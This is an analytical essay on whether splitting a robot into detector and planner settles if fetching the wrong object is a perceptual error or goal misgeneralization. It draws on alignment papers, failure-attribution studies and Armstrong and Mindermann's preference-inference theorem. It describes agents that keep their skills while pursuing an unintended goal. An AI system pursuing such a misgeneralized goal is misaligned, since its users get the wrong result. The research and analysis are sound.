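# Does splitting an agent into detector and planner settle whether a wrong-object error is a goal error or a perceptual error?

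## A robot that fetches the wrong object, and two ways to describe its error

Many robots and software agents that follow instructions have two parts that engineers build separately. The detector takes sensor data, usually camera images, and returns the objects in view, each with a label and a confidence score. The planner uses this output and an instruction to choose actions. AI safety researchers distinguish between failures in which a learning system lacks a skill that a new situation requires and failures in which it has the skills but uses them for something its designers did not intend. When an agent with a detector and a planner acts on the wrong object, either description could fit, and there are two views on whether the division into parts settles which one is correct.

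### The mug and the bowl

A hypothetical kitchen robot receives the instruction "bring the mug". On the counter are a white bowl and a mug with its handle turned to the wall. The detector labels the bowl "mug" with a confidence score of 0.91, and the mug "bowl" with a score of 0.78. The planner looks up "mug" in the detector's list of objects, finds a path to the listed position, and directs the robot to pick up the bowl and bring it to the table, which it does without a slip.

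The interface is the data that the detector passes to the planner. Here it is a list of labelled objects with positions and scores, though some systems omit the scores. The planner has a goal condition, which is the test for whether the task is done. For this robot, the condition is "holding an object labelled mug". The robot is holding a bowl that the detector labelled "mug", so the condition is true and the robot has succeeded by the planner's test.

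Philosophers call the thing a word refers to its referent. The robot's mistake is a referent error because it acts competently on an object other than the one the instruction refers to. A referent error may be a perceptual error, in which the robot misjudges what an object is, or a goal error, in which it pursues something other than what the user or designer intended.

Real agents that split perception from planning make this sort of mistake. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches simulated homes for a named object. Its perception model writes a short text with the object categories in view and the distance to the goal, and a separate model uses the text to pick the next move. Unlike the kitchen planner, this second model also receives the camera images. On one benchmark, 43% of the failures came from a wrong report about whether the goal was in view.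 Some of these reports missed a visible goal, and others included a goal that was not there, which is the kitchen robot's error.

A robot can also pick up the wrong object when its detector has worked correctly. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes a robot told to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box. The detector found the candidate bowls. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, then selected the bowl next to the ramekin, and the arm grasped it. Someone watching only the arm would see a clean grasp of the wrong object, much as in the kitchen.

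Some classification schemes use only that outward view. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) has a model sort a robot's failures into four classes from a sequence of camera images. Two classes are for the gripper, one is for human interference, and one is for task planning, which includes any case where the robot selects the wrong target object. The scheme has no class for perception, so the mug error would count as a planning error even if the detector had caused it.

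### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

The vocabulary for sorting such errors comes largely from two 2022 papers. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. One agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as well as before. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal. In a capability failure, the agent does nothing sensible. Their introduction also describes the coin case partly in terms of perception, since an agent trained on a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin" in another place. The paper that set out to separate goals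 from capabilities therefore uses both descriptions of a wrong-object error.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added a condition. On their account a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the behaviour as performing that task well. A model is capable of a task if quick tuning, such as a little further training, would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when three things hold in the new situation:

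- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues call an error a capability failure if the model lacks the required capabilities. In one of their examples, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When they turned its view of the scene upside down, its behaviour broke down and it got stuck near the top of the map. The kitchen case is harder to classify because the robot's behaviour stays intact but ends at the wrong object.

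The kitchen robot can drive, grip and carry, but whether it is capable of fetching the mug depends on what counts as quick tuning, a notion that Shah and colleagues themselves call provisional. If a few dozen labelled photographs of bowls would fix the detector, the robot arguably has the capability and its error counts as goal misgeneralization, but not if tuning may change only the planner.

Two examples in the paper's appendices each favor one of these descriptions. In one, an assistant books flights using a score θ·φ(flight), where the fixed function φ extracts three features (cost, number of stops, and whether the flight is at night) and θ holds a learned weight for each. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, which fit the same past choices, so it books expensive night flights. Shah and colleagues let tuning change only θ in this example, so any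 choice that requires a feature missing from φ is outside the assistant's capabilities. If the robot's detector corresponds to φ and its goal condition to θ, a detector that cannot tell bowls from mugs produces a capability failure.

The other example is an image classifier trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. It learned to label any picture with snow "wolf". Shah and colleagues interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, while the ability to detect image features survived. On that interpretation, the kitchen detector has a misgeneralized goal of its own. I think the two examples conflict because the boundary of the system is drawn differently in each, and the definition doesn't determine where it should be.

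### What behaviour alone can show

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for whether a failing system still pursues a goal. The test needs no access to the system's internals. The idea comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which distinguishes describing a system as a device, by giving a rule from inputs to outputs, from describing it as an agent, by giving the function it optimizes. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

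The test compares how well the two descriptions explain a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did. For the agent description, one takes each possible reward function R, asks how probable τ would be if the system were pursuing R, and averages over all R, weighted by their prior plausibility η(R):

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

The device description is defined the same way, with simple input-output rules in place of reward functions. If the two descriptions are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)). Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new situation combined with p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ) on average. Ranking the reward functions by p(τ | R) · η(R) shows which goal the system appears to pursue.

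They tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where any accessible square could be the goal. The devices responded only to the kind of square directly in front of them. A script generated four kinds of path. In the results a lower number means a better explanation:

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
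| Goal moved, shortest path to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, random steps unless the path meets the memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal and start anywhere, shortest path to the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the old goal position counts as the work of an agent, and the random wandering does not. The researchers intended this result and wrote the paths to be clear cases. They concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

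In the kitchen example, the robot takes a direct path to the bowl, grips it and brings it back. The goal "bring the bowl" explains this behavior well, and much better than a rule about what lies directly ahead. The reward is low because the user has no mug. The test would therefore classify the error as goal misgeneralization, with the bowl as the apparent goal.

An observer could not tell from the path why the robot went to the bowl. A robot that seeks the bowl takes the same path as one that seeks the mug but has the wrong position for it. The path is equally probable under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule watching it does not change the observer's odds between them. This problem could not arise in the gridworld, because the goals were squares and the simulated agents had their own position right. The more general framework of Orseau and colleagues allows for an agent with an imperfect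 model of its surroundings, but the observer then has to assume which mistakes are likely, because one trip across a kitchen is not enough to infer this.

More trips would help somewhat, and another experiment by Langosco and colleagues illustrates how far. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. If the designers meant it to collect lines, this is goal misgeneralization, and the agent's goal seems to depend more on colour than on shape.

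Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the maze in a simpler form and trained over a thousand agents. An agent receives its image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and green grids. When the researchers made the test line green instead of red, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem. These agents had probably learned to find the yellow line through the green grid, and others through the red one. The grid an agent relied on varied with the random seed of its training run.

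The agents' apparent preference for colour was therefore largely an effect of detection. The results fit this account only loosely. The agents' choices between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line, and a few agents behaved in ways the account does not cover. Even this partial explanation took more than ten million test episodes with systematically varied objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek still classified the error as goal misgeneralization after finding a perceptual mechanism for it.

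Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, concludes that examples of this kind establish only behavioural goal misgeneralization, because researchers can see what a system does but cannot tell which goal, if any, it has learned. Hadshar adds that goal and capability failures are often hard to tell apart in practice. Later work still relies on behavioural evidence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) diagnoses goal misgeneralization by checking that an agent performs capably in ordinary levels and scores well on a substitute goal in levels where that goal diverges from the intended one. The kitchen robot would meet both criteria, with "bring the bowl" as the substitute goal.

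Looking at the modules is attractive because an observer of a single trained network has little besides behaviour to go on. In the kitchen robot, an engineer can read the list and see the label "mug" at the bowl's position. In the *FIT-MAC* case, a similar inspection showed that the detector had found the bowls and that the error was in choosing among them.

### Why the class matters

Classifying the error correctly matters because a repair that usually helps with one class of failure can be useless or harmful for the other. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) illustrate this in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* with an agent that plans ahead, using a transition model to predict the state that will follow an action and a reward model to score the predicted states. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically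 biased, a better transition model could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

In the kitchen example, the transition model corresponds to the planner's predictions of how the wheels, arm and gripper will move things. With better predictions, the robot delivers the bowl faster and drops it less often. The reward model corresponds to the goal condition, which scores a state by whether the gripper holds something labelled "mug".

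The detector is neither a reward model nor a transition model. Ngo and colleagues illustrate planning with an agent called PlaNet, which has a third learned part, a representation of the current state inferred from its observations. The detector belongs to that part, and their argument does not cover repairs to it. A better detector would fix the robot's error, much as a better transition model fixes clumsiness. But while the detector stays the same, every improvement in planning leads the robot to bring more bowls to the table, as one would expect with a biased reward model.

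There is some reason to doubt that each part of an agent corresponds to one class of error. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. It accepts the division into goal and capability failures as a sensible abstraction from behaviour, but argues that improving the estimator reduces both, because a better estimator reflects a better grasp of what the agent can do and also rejects bad targets. The estimator is not a detector, so the parallel is only suggestive.

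### The two positions

On one view, splitting the agent into modules lets an engineer classify the error by finding the faulty module. The engineer can read what one module passes to the other, or replace one module's output with a correct one and see whether the task then succeeds. The kitchen robot's planner acted correctly on a wrong label, so on this view the error is perceptual. *TiPToP* (2026), which describes a modular robot that rearranges objects, lists the ability to trace each failure to a module as a key advantage of the design.

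On the other view, splitting the agent only moves the ambiguity into the detector's labels. The planner's goal condition is written in those labels, so the robot pursues whatever the detector labels "mug", and a labelling mistake is also a mistake about what to pursue. We can then describe the same robot as misperceiving a bowl or as pursuing the wrong class of things, depending on what the label "mug" means.

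## The case that separate modules make the error classifiable

The argument that the mug error is perceptual comes from engineering practice, where people who maintain a system with several parts need to know which part to repair. It has four steps:

1. An engineer can read what the detector passes to the planner.
2. The detector and the planner each have their own standard of correctness.
3. A module is at fault when its output is wrong for the input it received.
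4. So a wrong label followed by a correct choice is a perceptual error, and a correct label followed by a wrong choice is a goal error or a planning error.

An engineer can read the kitchen robot's interface because it is a short list that anyone can check against the counter. An end-to-end policy, a single network that turns camera images directly into movements, has no such list. Mirghasemi and Taheri (2026) argue in *F2A-ObjectNav* that, in robots that search for objects, developers can interpret and replace separate modules one at a time, while an end-to-end policy depends so closely on its training that its failures are harder to analyse.

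The detector and the planner have independent standards of correctness. An engineer can grade the detector on a folder of photographs, with no planner attached, by checking each label against the annotation standard (the human rules and examples for which objects should receive it). The planner is correct if its actions would make the goal condition true, assuming the detector's list were accurate. The engineer can test that on invented lists, with no camera.

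The argument depends mostly on its definition of fault. Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for teams that build machine-learning systems, explains the idea with a program that decides whether a photograph shows a Siamese cat. A detector crops the photograph to the cat, and a classifier then judges the breed. In one case the detector cropped the picture to a pile of rocks, and the classifier reported no Siamese cat. Ng calls the classifier "blameless", because a person who saw only the rocks would have given the same answer. The kitchen planner is in the same position, because a person who had only the detector's list would also have sent the arm to the bowl.

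The same reasoning applies to the detector, whose input image may lack the evidence it needs. *RoboQuest* (2026) applies a rule for this to agents that search and inspect their surroundings. When an agent makes an error without noticing, the procedure uses the simulator's records to check what was visible in each image the agent received. The error counts as a wrong decision if the agent had observed the deciding evidence, and as missing evidence otherwise. In the kitchen, the mug's handle faced the wall, so "bowl" may have been a reasonable label for the part of the mug visible to the camera. But the hidden handle doesn't explain the label given to the bowl, which is the one the robot acted on.

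### Four combinations of label and choice

Labels can be right or wrong, and so can the planner's choice given those labels, which makes four cases:

| | Choice right given the labels | Choice wrong given the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels right | No error in either module. The planner selects the mug. | Goal or planning error. The list is accurate, and the planner selects the bowl. |
| Labels wrong | Perceptual error. The detector labels the bowl "mug", and the planner selects the object labelled "mug". | Error in both modules. The detector labels the bowl "mug", and the planner selects an object with some other label. |

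The mug-and-bowl case belongs in the lower left cell. The *FIT-MAC* robot, which picked the wrong bowl from accurate detections, belongs in the upper right.

When both modules err, the errors can cancel out. The kitchen detector swapped the labels of the two objects. If the planner had also erred by selecting the object labelled "bowl", the robot would have brought the mug. An engineer reading the interface would find two faults in a run that the user considered a success.

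If the detector labels every object correctly and the planner still chooses the wrong one, the error can be either a goal error or a planning error, and the engineer has to look inside the planner to tell which. If the intended object was a mug but the planner learned the goal condition "holding an object labelled bowl" in training, the error is goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it. If the goal condition is "holding an object labelled mug" but the planner mixes up two positions on the list, the goal is correct and the plan doesn't achieve it. Ngo and colleagues similarly distinguish a biased reward model from a faulty transition model.

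Some researchers who sort failures by module don't separate perceptual errors from goal errors. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 81 failed household tasks in simulation and counted selecting a wrong target as a planning failure. Three reviewers independently sorted 30 of the failures into planning, navigation and manipulation, using video, the planner's history and the simulator's record of where objects were. All three agreed on 26, and Fleiss' kappa, an agreement score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86. This suggests that people can apply such categories consistently. But none of the three categories is for perception, so the result does not show that reviewers would agree on which errors are perceptual and which are goal errors.

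Engineers can also design a planner so that some wrong choices cannot occur. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, built a household agent that works in two phases. A vision-language model first explores the home and records facts such as "the apple is in the fridge" and which object each name refers to. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions, while a formal model of the household's rules blocks any action whose preconditions do not hold. Fixed parsing rules extract the goal from the benchmark's task description, so the planner cannot learn a different one.

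Every plan this agent produces is executable if the formal model is sound and each name is attached to the right object. The agent completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks on one benchmark and 90.3% to 97.8% on another, depending on the size of its language model. Albinhassan and colleagues traced the remaining failures mainly to the exploration phase. This design is probably the strongest recent form of the argument because it excludes many, though not all, of the competing explanations. An executable plan can still miss the goal, so the agent also needs a search procedure to compare plans.

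### Replacing one output at a time

A wrong label on the list may not have caused the failure, since the task may never have depended on it. The replacement test checks whether it did. In Ng's version, a person draws the correct crop by hand and runs the classifier on it. If the classifier's answer is now right, the error belongs to the detector; otherwise, it belongs to the classifier. After a hundred cases, a team knows which module to work on.

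Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, automated the test for agents that follow written directions through simulated homes. Their method, CanTest, divides an agent into four capabilities: perception, memory, planning and decision, which is the choice of the next movement. It processes a failed run as follows:

1. Obtain a reference output for each capability. For perception, this is the set of labels and bounding boxes that an image-tagging model called RAM produces for the same view. For memory, it is the sequence of reference labels from earlier views. For planning, it is the route that an expert program finds with the full map. For decision, it is the movement that the agent's own plan called for.
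2. Compare the agent's outputs with the references, and record each error as a pair (C, t), where C is the capability and t is the time step.
3. For each pair, return to time t, put the reference output in place of the agent's output, and let the agent continue from there.
4. Keep the pairs for which the new run succeeds.
5. Attribute the failure to the earliest of these.

In symbols, let τ be the failed run and τ^(C,t) the new run after the correction of C at time t. Define δ(C, t) as 1 if τ^(C,t) succeeds and 0 if it fails. The responsible error is then

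(C*, t*) = arg min t, over all pairs with δ(C, t) = 1.

CanTest would probably register the kitchen robot's mistake at the perception stage. A language model scores the distance between the agent's label and the reference label, from 0 for "sofa" and "couch" to 0.9 for "bed" and "microwave", with plausible confusions such as "cabinet" and "refrigerator" at 0.6. Chen and colleagues also list finer types of failure, including "object confusion", which they class as perceptual. In this failure, the agent mistakes its target for a similar object and goes to the wrong place.

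Chen and colleagues applied CanTest to three navigation agents. To check the reference outputs, they measured how many of the failures attributed to each capability disappeared when the reference replaced that capability's output:

| Agent | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | 84.35% | 81.30% | 87.05% | 95.13% |
| MGDM | 83.53% | 82.35% | 86.41% | 94.90% |
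| Mem2Ego | 85.83% | 83.64% | 89.71% | 96.69% |

The repair rate for perception was about 84% to 86%, so in most of the failures that CanTest attributed to perception, the agent could complete the task once it had the reference labels. This is what the argument predicts for the kitchen robot, whose planner would fetch the mug if the list were accurate.

Rates below 100% are odd, because CanTest attributes a failure to an error only if correcting that error makes the run succeed. Chen and colleagues say errors in perception, memory and planning are more complex because they can spread to later decisions. That might explain why such errors are hard to repair in general, but not why a correction would work during attribution and fail during the repair test.

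The four reference outputs also apply different standards. CanTest judges a decision against the agent's own plan, which matches Ng's idea that a module should be judged only on the input it received. But it judges a plan against the full map, so it can mark a planner wrong for responding sensibly to a false label. The kitchen planner would fail that comparison, though it would pass Ng's standard. For perception, CanTest counts a label as correct if it agrees with another model, RAM, so it would miss any mistake that both models make. The method also assumes that exactly one capability is responsible for each failure. When several corrections would work, it chooses the earliest error by convention.

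Other definitions of fault give different results. *NovaPlan* (2026), which describes a robot that plans with generated video, assigns a failed action to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use. Over thirty trials, 3D object tracking had the highest failure rate, at 20.0%, followed by depth estimation at 12.9%. Object segmentation, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, had no failures. The rule works for distorted depth maps and broken trajectories, but taken literally it would miss the kitchen error, because a planner can use a wrong label as easily as a right one.

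### One planner with four object lists

Researchers can also run the replacement in the other direction, by starting with a perfect detector and making it worse. Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, did this with household tasks in simulated apartments. Their agent used the language model GPT-5.2 for both memory and planning, and a separate perception module supplied a list of the objects in view. They kept the rest of the agent fixed and varied the list on a subset of 45 tasks. The table also gives the average number of actions and the amount of text the language model processed, in tokens (short pieces of text):

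| Source of the object list | Success rate | Actions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, complete and correct | 74.0% | 26.6 | 113,100 |
| Simulator, 20% of objects dropped at random | 72.0% | 26.6 | 108,200 |
| Simulator, 40% of objects dropped at random | 64.0% | 31.0 | 126,600 |
| Vision-language model | 62.0% | 34.0 | 211,800 |

The agent failed 26% of the tasks even with a perfect object list, so the detector cannot have caused those failures. In the wider experiments, which also used perfect lists, Lim and colleagues describe agents that responded to "I'm tired" by going to a sofa instead of a bed, a wrong-object error made with correct labels. An engineer can also use the experiments to decide what to work on first. Removing the planner's running summary of what it had already done cut success to 38.0%, a much larger loss than any of the worse object lists caused.

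The vision-language model did more damage than the random drops, which Lim and colleagues attribute to its errors being systematic. An agent that loses an object at random can often recover it by moving closer. If each view has an independent 40% chance of omitting an object, the chance of missing it five times in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A model that does not recognize a certain refrigerator is likely to miss it again from the next position. Its mistakes also tended to fall on objects that the task required, such as the refrigerator in a task that involves filling a container. The memory module then suggested the wrong room to visit, and the mistake affected later parts of the task. The token count nearly doubled as the planner produced longer reasoning while trying to recover.

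The success rates alone are weak evidence for this explanation. The gap between 64.0% and 62.0% is about one task out of 45, and none of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of successes. Lim and colleagues don't report what share of objects the vision-language model missed, so we can't compare results at equal error rates. The rise in actions and tokens is better evidence that the model's errors were of a more harmful kind.

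The experiment also doesn't test the kitchen robot's error. The vision-language model named only types of object, and the simulator then gave the planner the identity of every visible object of those types. If the model had mistaken a bowl for a mug while a mug was in view, the planner would have received the real mug's identity. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a fully independent detector would do more harm than this setup shows.

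### Failures on physical robots

The earlier *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) gave the modular view strong support outside simulation. A robot searched six unfamiliar homes for everyday objects such as a chair, a toilet or a bed. Over 60 attempts, an agent with separate learned modules succeeded 90% of the time. An end-to-end agent succeeded 23% of the time, down from 77% in simulation.

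Gervet and colleagues trace the difference to what passes between the modules. In the modular agent, a segmentation model serves as the detector. Its labels go into a top-down map of the home, and the modules that choose where to go use only this map. Simulated and real images differ a great deal, but the maps look much the same, so the researchers could use a detector trained on real images without retraining the rest of the agent. This mattered because the score of a detector trained on simulated images, on a standard accuracy measure, fell from 0.45 to 0.10 when they tested it on real ones. In the end-to-end agent, changing the segmentation model meant training a new policy.

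Gervet and colleagues could also inspect the map, the exploration goals and the plans to find out why the modular agent failed. They traced five of its six failures in the real homes to the depth sensor, one to poor exploration and none to segmentation. Noise in the depth readings could make an open doorway look blocked, and reflections in mirrors and televisions corrupted the map. One mirror caused a second bed to appear on the map. The label "bed" was arguably right for what the camera saw, but the position was wrong, so a perceptual error need not involve a wrong label.

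The absence of segmentation failures doesn't mean the detector was always right. A simpler agent in the same study used the same kind of map and detector but always explored the nearest unknown area. It failed 12 times in the same homes, and the researchers attributed three of those failures to segmentation. Whether a detector's mistake causes a task to fail depends partly on where the rest of the agent moves the camera.

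Gervet and colleagues tested a modular agent in 1,093 simulated episodes. It reached its goal in 733 with its own detector and in 843 with perfect segmentation, so they attributed 110 failures to the detector. Quadrupling the time limit raised the total to 876, so they attributed another 33 failures to exploration. They examined the remaining 217 by hand and found that the agent was stuck in a narrow passage in 60. In the other 157, it had reached an object of the right kind that the benchmark's annotators had failed to mark, and Gervet and colleagues counted these as successes. Missing annotations had therefore caused more apparent failures than the detector, and testing with perfect segmentation could not reveal this because the same annotations defined it.

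A more recent study, *FEIJOA* (Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues, 2026), suggests that wrong-object errors can be rare in a capable modular system. Its four-legged robot, which had an arm, attempted 50 tasks, such as putting soda cans in a recycling bin. Half of the instructions required the robot to work out at least one target from a description such as "the closest container". The robot completed 35 tasks and settled on the wrong object in only one trial. Of the 15 failures, 13 came from physical skills and 2 from either grounding (matching words to objects) or the agent's reasoning.

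This breakdown separates errors in physical execution from errors in grounding or reasoning, which helps in deciding what to repair. But it doesn't separate grounding from reasoning, and classifying the mug error requires that distinction. The robot's design also makes the two harder to tell apart. A language model writes a query for the detector, checks the objects it returns and revises the query if they don't fit the instruction, so perception and reasoning are less separate than in the kitchen robot.

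### What defenders of this view concede

Ng accepts that some errors can't be clearly attributed to one module. A detector may crop a photograph of a cat so badly that the classifier misses the cat, even though a skilled person could still recognize it from the same crop. A better detector or a better classifier would have prevented the mistake. The replacement test attributes it to the detector, and Ng recommends the test as a way to decide where to focus effort. Ng says that when such cases are few, a team can attribute them to either module and get similar results.

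Albinhassan and colleagues acknowledge that their formal rules cannot recover an object that the exploration phase failed to perceive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CanTest needs expert references, which are easy to get in a simulator but not in a real home. Outside simulation, people would have to supply some of the correct labels, so the method would depend on their judgement of what each object is.

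The most important concession for wrong-object errors is that a system can fail even when every module works correctly. Ng's example is a driverless car with one module that detects cars, another that detects pedestrians and a third that plans a path. Each may perform as well as a person given the same input, and the car may still drive badly because no module detects the lane markings. Ng concludes that the engineers should redesign the pipeline. The kitchen robot could fail in the same way if there were two mugs on the counter and the user had pointed at one. The detector would label both "mug", the planner would select the nearer one, and the robot might bring the wrong mug with no error in either module.

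## The case that separate modules only move the ambiguity

Every test in the engineering argument compares the detector's label with a correct one, so someone must already know what the label should be. Opponents of that argument consider the robot as a whole. They treat the detector and the planner as mathematical functions, combine them, and find that the combination fits more than one account of the robot's goal.

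### What the two modules maximize together

Let x be an object that the robot could bring and d the detector, so that d(x) is the label for x. The planner has a utility function U, which gives each label a number. In the kitchen, U("mug") = 1 and every other label gets 0. From the set X of objects in view, the robot brings the one with the highest number,

x* = arg max U(d(x)), over all x in X,

and stays where it is if no object gets more than 0.

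U assigns numbers to labels, but the robot brings objects. The function V(x) = U(d(x)) assigns numbers directly to objects, and a robot that maximized V would make the same choices. V therefore describes what the whole robot pursues, and nobody can tell from V alone which part of it came from d and which from U. The derivation also works for longer tasks if x is a state of the world that some plan would produce and d(x) is the list of labels in that state.

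Take a kitchen with four objects: a mug, a white bowl, a glass and a plate. The detector is a little better than the one in the original example. It labels the mug, the glass and the plate correctly, and its only mistake is to label the white bowl "mug". Two accounts of this robot are possible:

| Object | Detector's label | Wants mugs, misperceives bowls | Wants mugs or white bowls, perceives correctly |
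|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | "mug" | Takes it for a mug: 1 | Takes it for a mug: 1 |
| White bowl | "mug" | Takes it for a mug: 1 | Takes it for a white bowl: 1 |
| Glass | "glass" | Takes it for a glass: 0 | Takes it for a glass: 0 |
| Plate | "plate" | Takes it for a plate: 0 | Takes it for a plate: 0 |

The numbers are the same in every row, so the two accounts predict the same choice in every scene. Four objects can make 15 scenes with at least one object in view. In three of them there is neither a mug nor a bowl, and the robot brings nothing. In eight there is exactly one of the two, and it brings that one. In the last four there are both, and it needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the nearer one.

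Confidence scores don't settle whether the error is one of perception or of goals. Suppose the planner breaks ties by score, and the detector gives the mug 0.95 and the bowl 0.91. The robot takes the mug. This could be a perceptual error, because the robot is surer about the mug, or a goal error, because it likes mugs slightly more than bowls.

This argument depends on the mistake being systematic, as the vision-language model's mistakes were in Lim and colleagues' experiments. If the detector mislabelled the bowl at random in one view out of ten, the robot would usually ignore white bowls, so a preference for them would be a poor explanation of its behaviour.

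### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The four-object kitchen is a small example of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) considered how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. A policy π specifies an action for every state the agent could be in. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy.

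Their "planner", p, covers more than the kitchen robot's planning module. It includes everything between what an agent wants and what it does, such as biases, false beliefs and errors of perception, so the robot's detector would also be part of p.

A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. This is true because p can ignore the reward function and always return π. So even an observer who knew what an agent would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward function. The two accounts of the kitchen robot are both compatible with its policy. One pairs a reward for mugs with an error-prone planner, and the other pairs a reward for mugs or white bowls with an accurate planner.

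The planner in the proof is silly, and one might hope to exclude silly planners by preferring simple pairs to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity does not exclude them. They constructed three degenerate pairs, all compatible with any policy you like:

- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function, and the reward is 0 everywhere. On this account the kitchen robot wants nothing and merely makes the movements it makes.
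- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever action π prescribes and 0 for any other. The robot wants to make exactly the movements it makes.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever action π prescribes and 0 for any other. The robot hates the movements it makes and always does what it hates most.

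They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a thing. Applying p to R in any compatible pair yields π and takes only a few extra instructions, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. A few extra instructions also suffice to build each of the three degenerate pairs from π, so their complexity is within a small constant of the minimum for compatible pairs. This holds only for programming languages that can express the operations briefly, since someone could design a language in which a one-character program outputs the sensible pair.

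Reversing signs causes a further problem. For any planner p, define −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the original policy, and the description is only two minus signs longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants mugs and pursues them sensibly from one that hates mugs and plans against its own preferences.

The rest of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is weaker. They conjecture, with qualitative support, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to encode so much about human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy,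 since the policy is complicated too. Simplicity would then slightly favour the sensible pair over pairs built on top of the policy, but the sign-reversed pair would be almost as simple.

Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help settle whether the kitchen robot's error is in its goals or its perception. A full account of its behaviour has to mention white bowls once, either among the detector's errors or among the robot's goals, and neither version is clearly shorter.

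### What a visible interface rules out

The theorem concerns behaviour alone, but the engineer in the kitchen can also read the interface and the planner's code, which together exclude all three degenerate pairs. The planner isn't indifferent to the goal, because the robot brings plates if the engineer changes the goal condition to "holding an object labelled plate". The goal condition refers to labels, not movements, which excludes the greedy pair. The code searches for plans that make the condition true, which excludes the anti-greedy pair.

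In a discussion under the post *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that looking inside an algorithm avoids the theorem, because an observer can then attribute different preferences to two algorithms that behave identically. But he accepts that the observer must still assume that the internal parts that look like preferences really are the agent's preferences.

A count for the four-object kitchen shows how much the interface excludes. Let an account of the robot consist of what it takes each object for, out of the four kinds, and which of the four kinds it wants. There are 4⁴ = 256 possibilities for the first part and 2⁴ = 16 for the second, so 4,096 accounts in all. An account fits the robot's behaviour if it takes the mug and the bowl for kinds it wants, and the glass and the plate for kinds it doesn't. If it wants k kinds, there are k²(4 − k)² ways to do this. Adding up over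 all choices of wanted kinds gives

4·9 + 6·16 + 4·9 = 168.

Behaviour alone therefore leaves 168 accounts. The engineer then reads the list and finds that the mug and the bowl share one label, the glass and the plate each have their own, and the goal condition names only the shared label. That leaves 4·3·2 = 24 accounts. None of them has the robot seeing bowls as bowls and wanting them anyway, because the planner receives nothing that distinguishes a bowl from a mug.

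The 24 accounts differ only in which kind of object each label stands for. If "mug", "glass" and "plate" have their ordinary English meanings, only one account remains, in which the robot wants mugs and misperceives bowls. This is a considerable success for the modular view.

But the count assumed that each label stands for a single kind. If a label can stand for a combination, a version of the rival account is still possible. On this robot's list, "mug" could mean "mug or white bowl", in which case the detector applies the label correctly and the planner's goal covers both kinds of object. Nothing on the list contradicts this. The engineer has ruled out most of the alternatives the theorem allows, but not those that reinterpret the labels.

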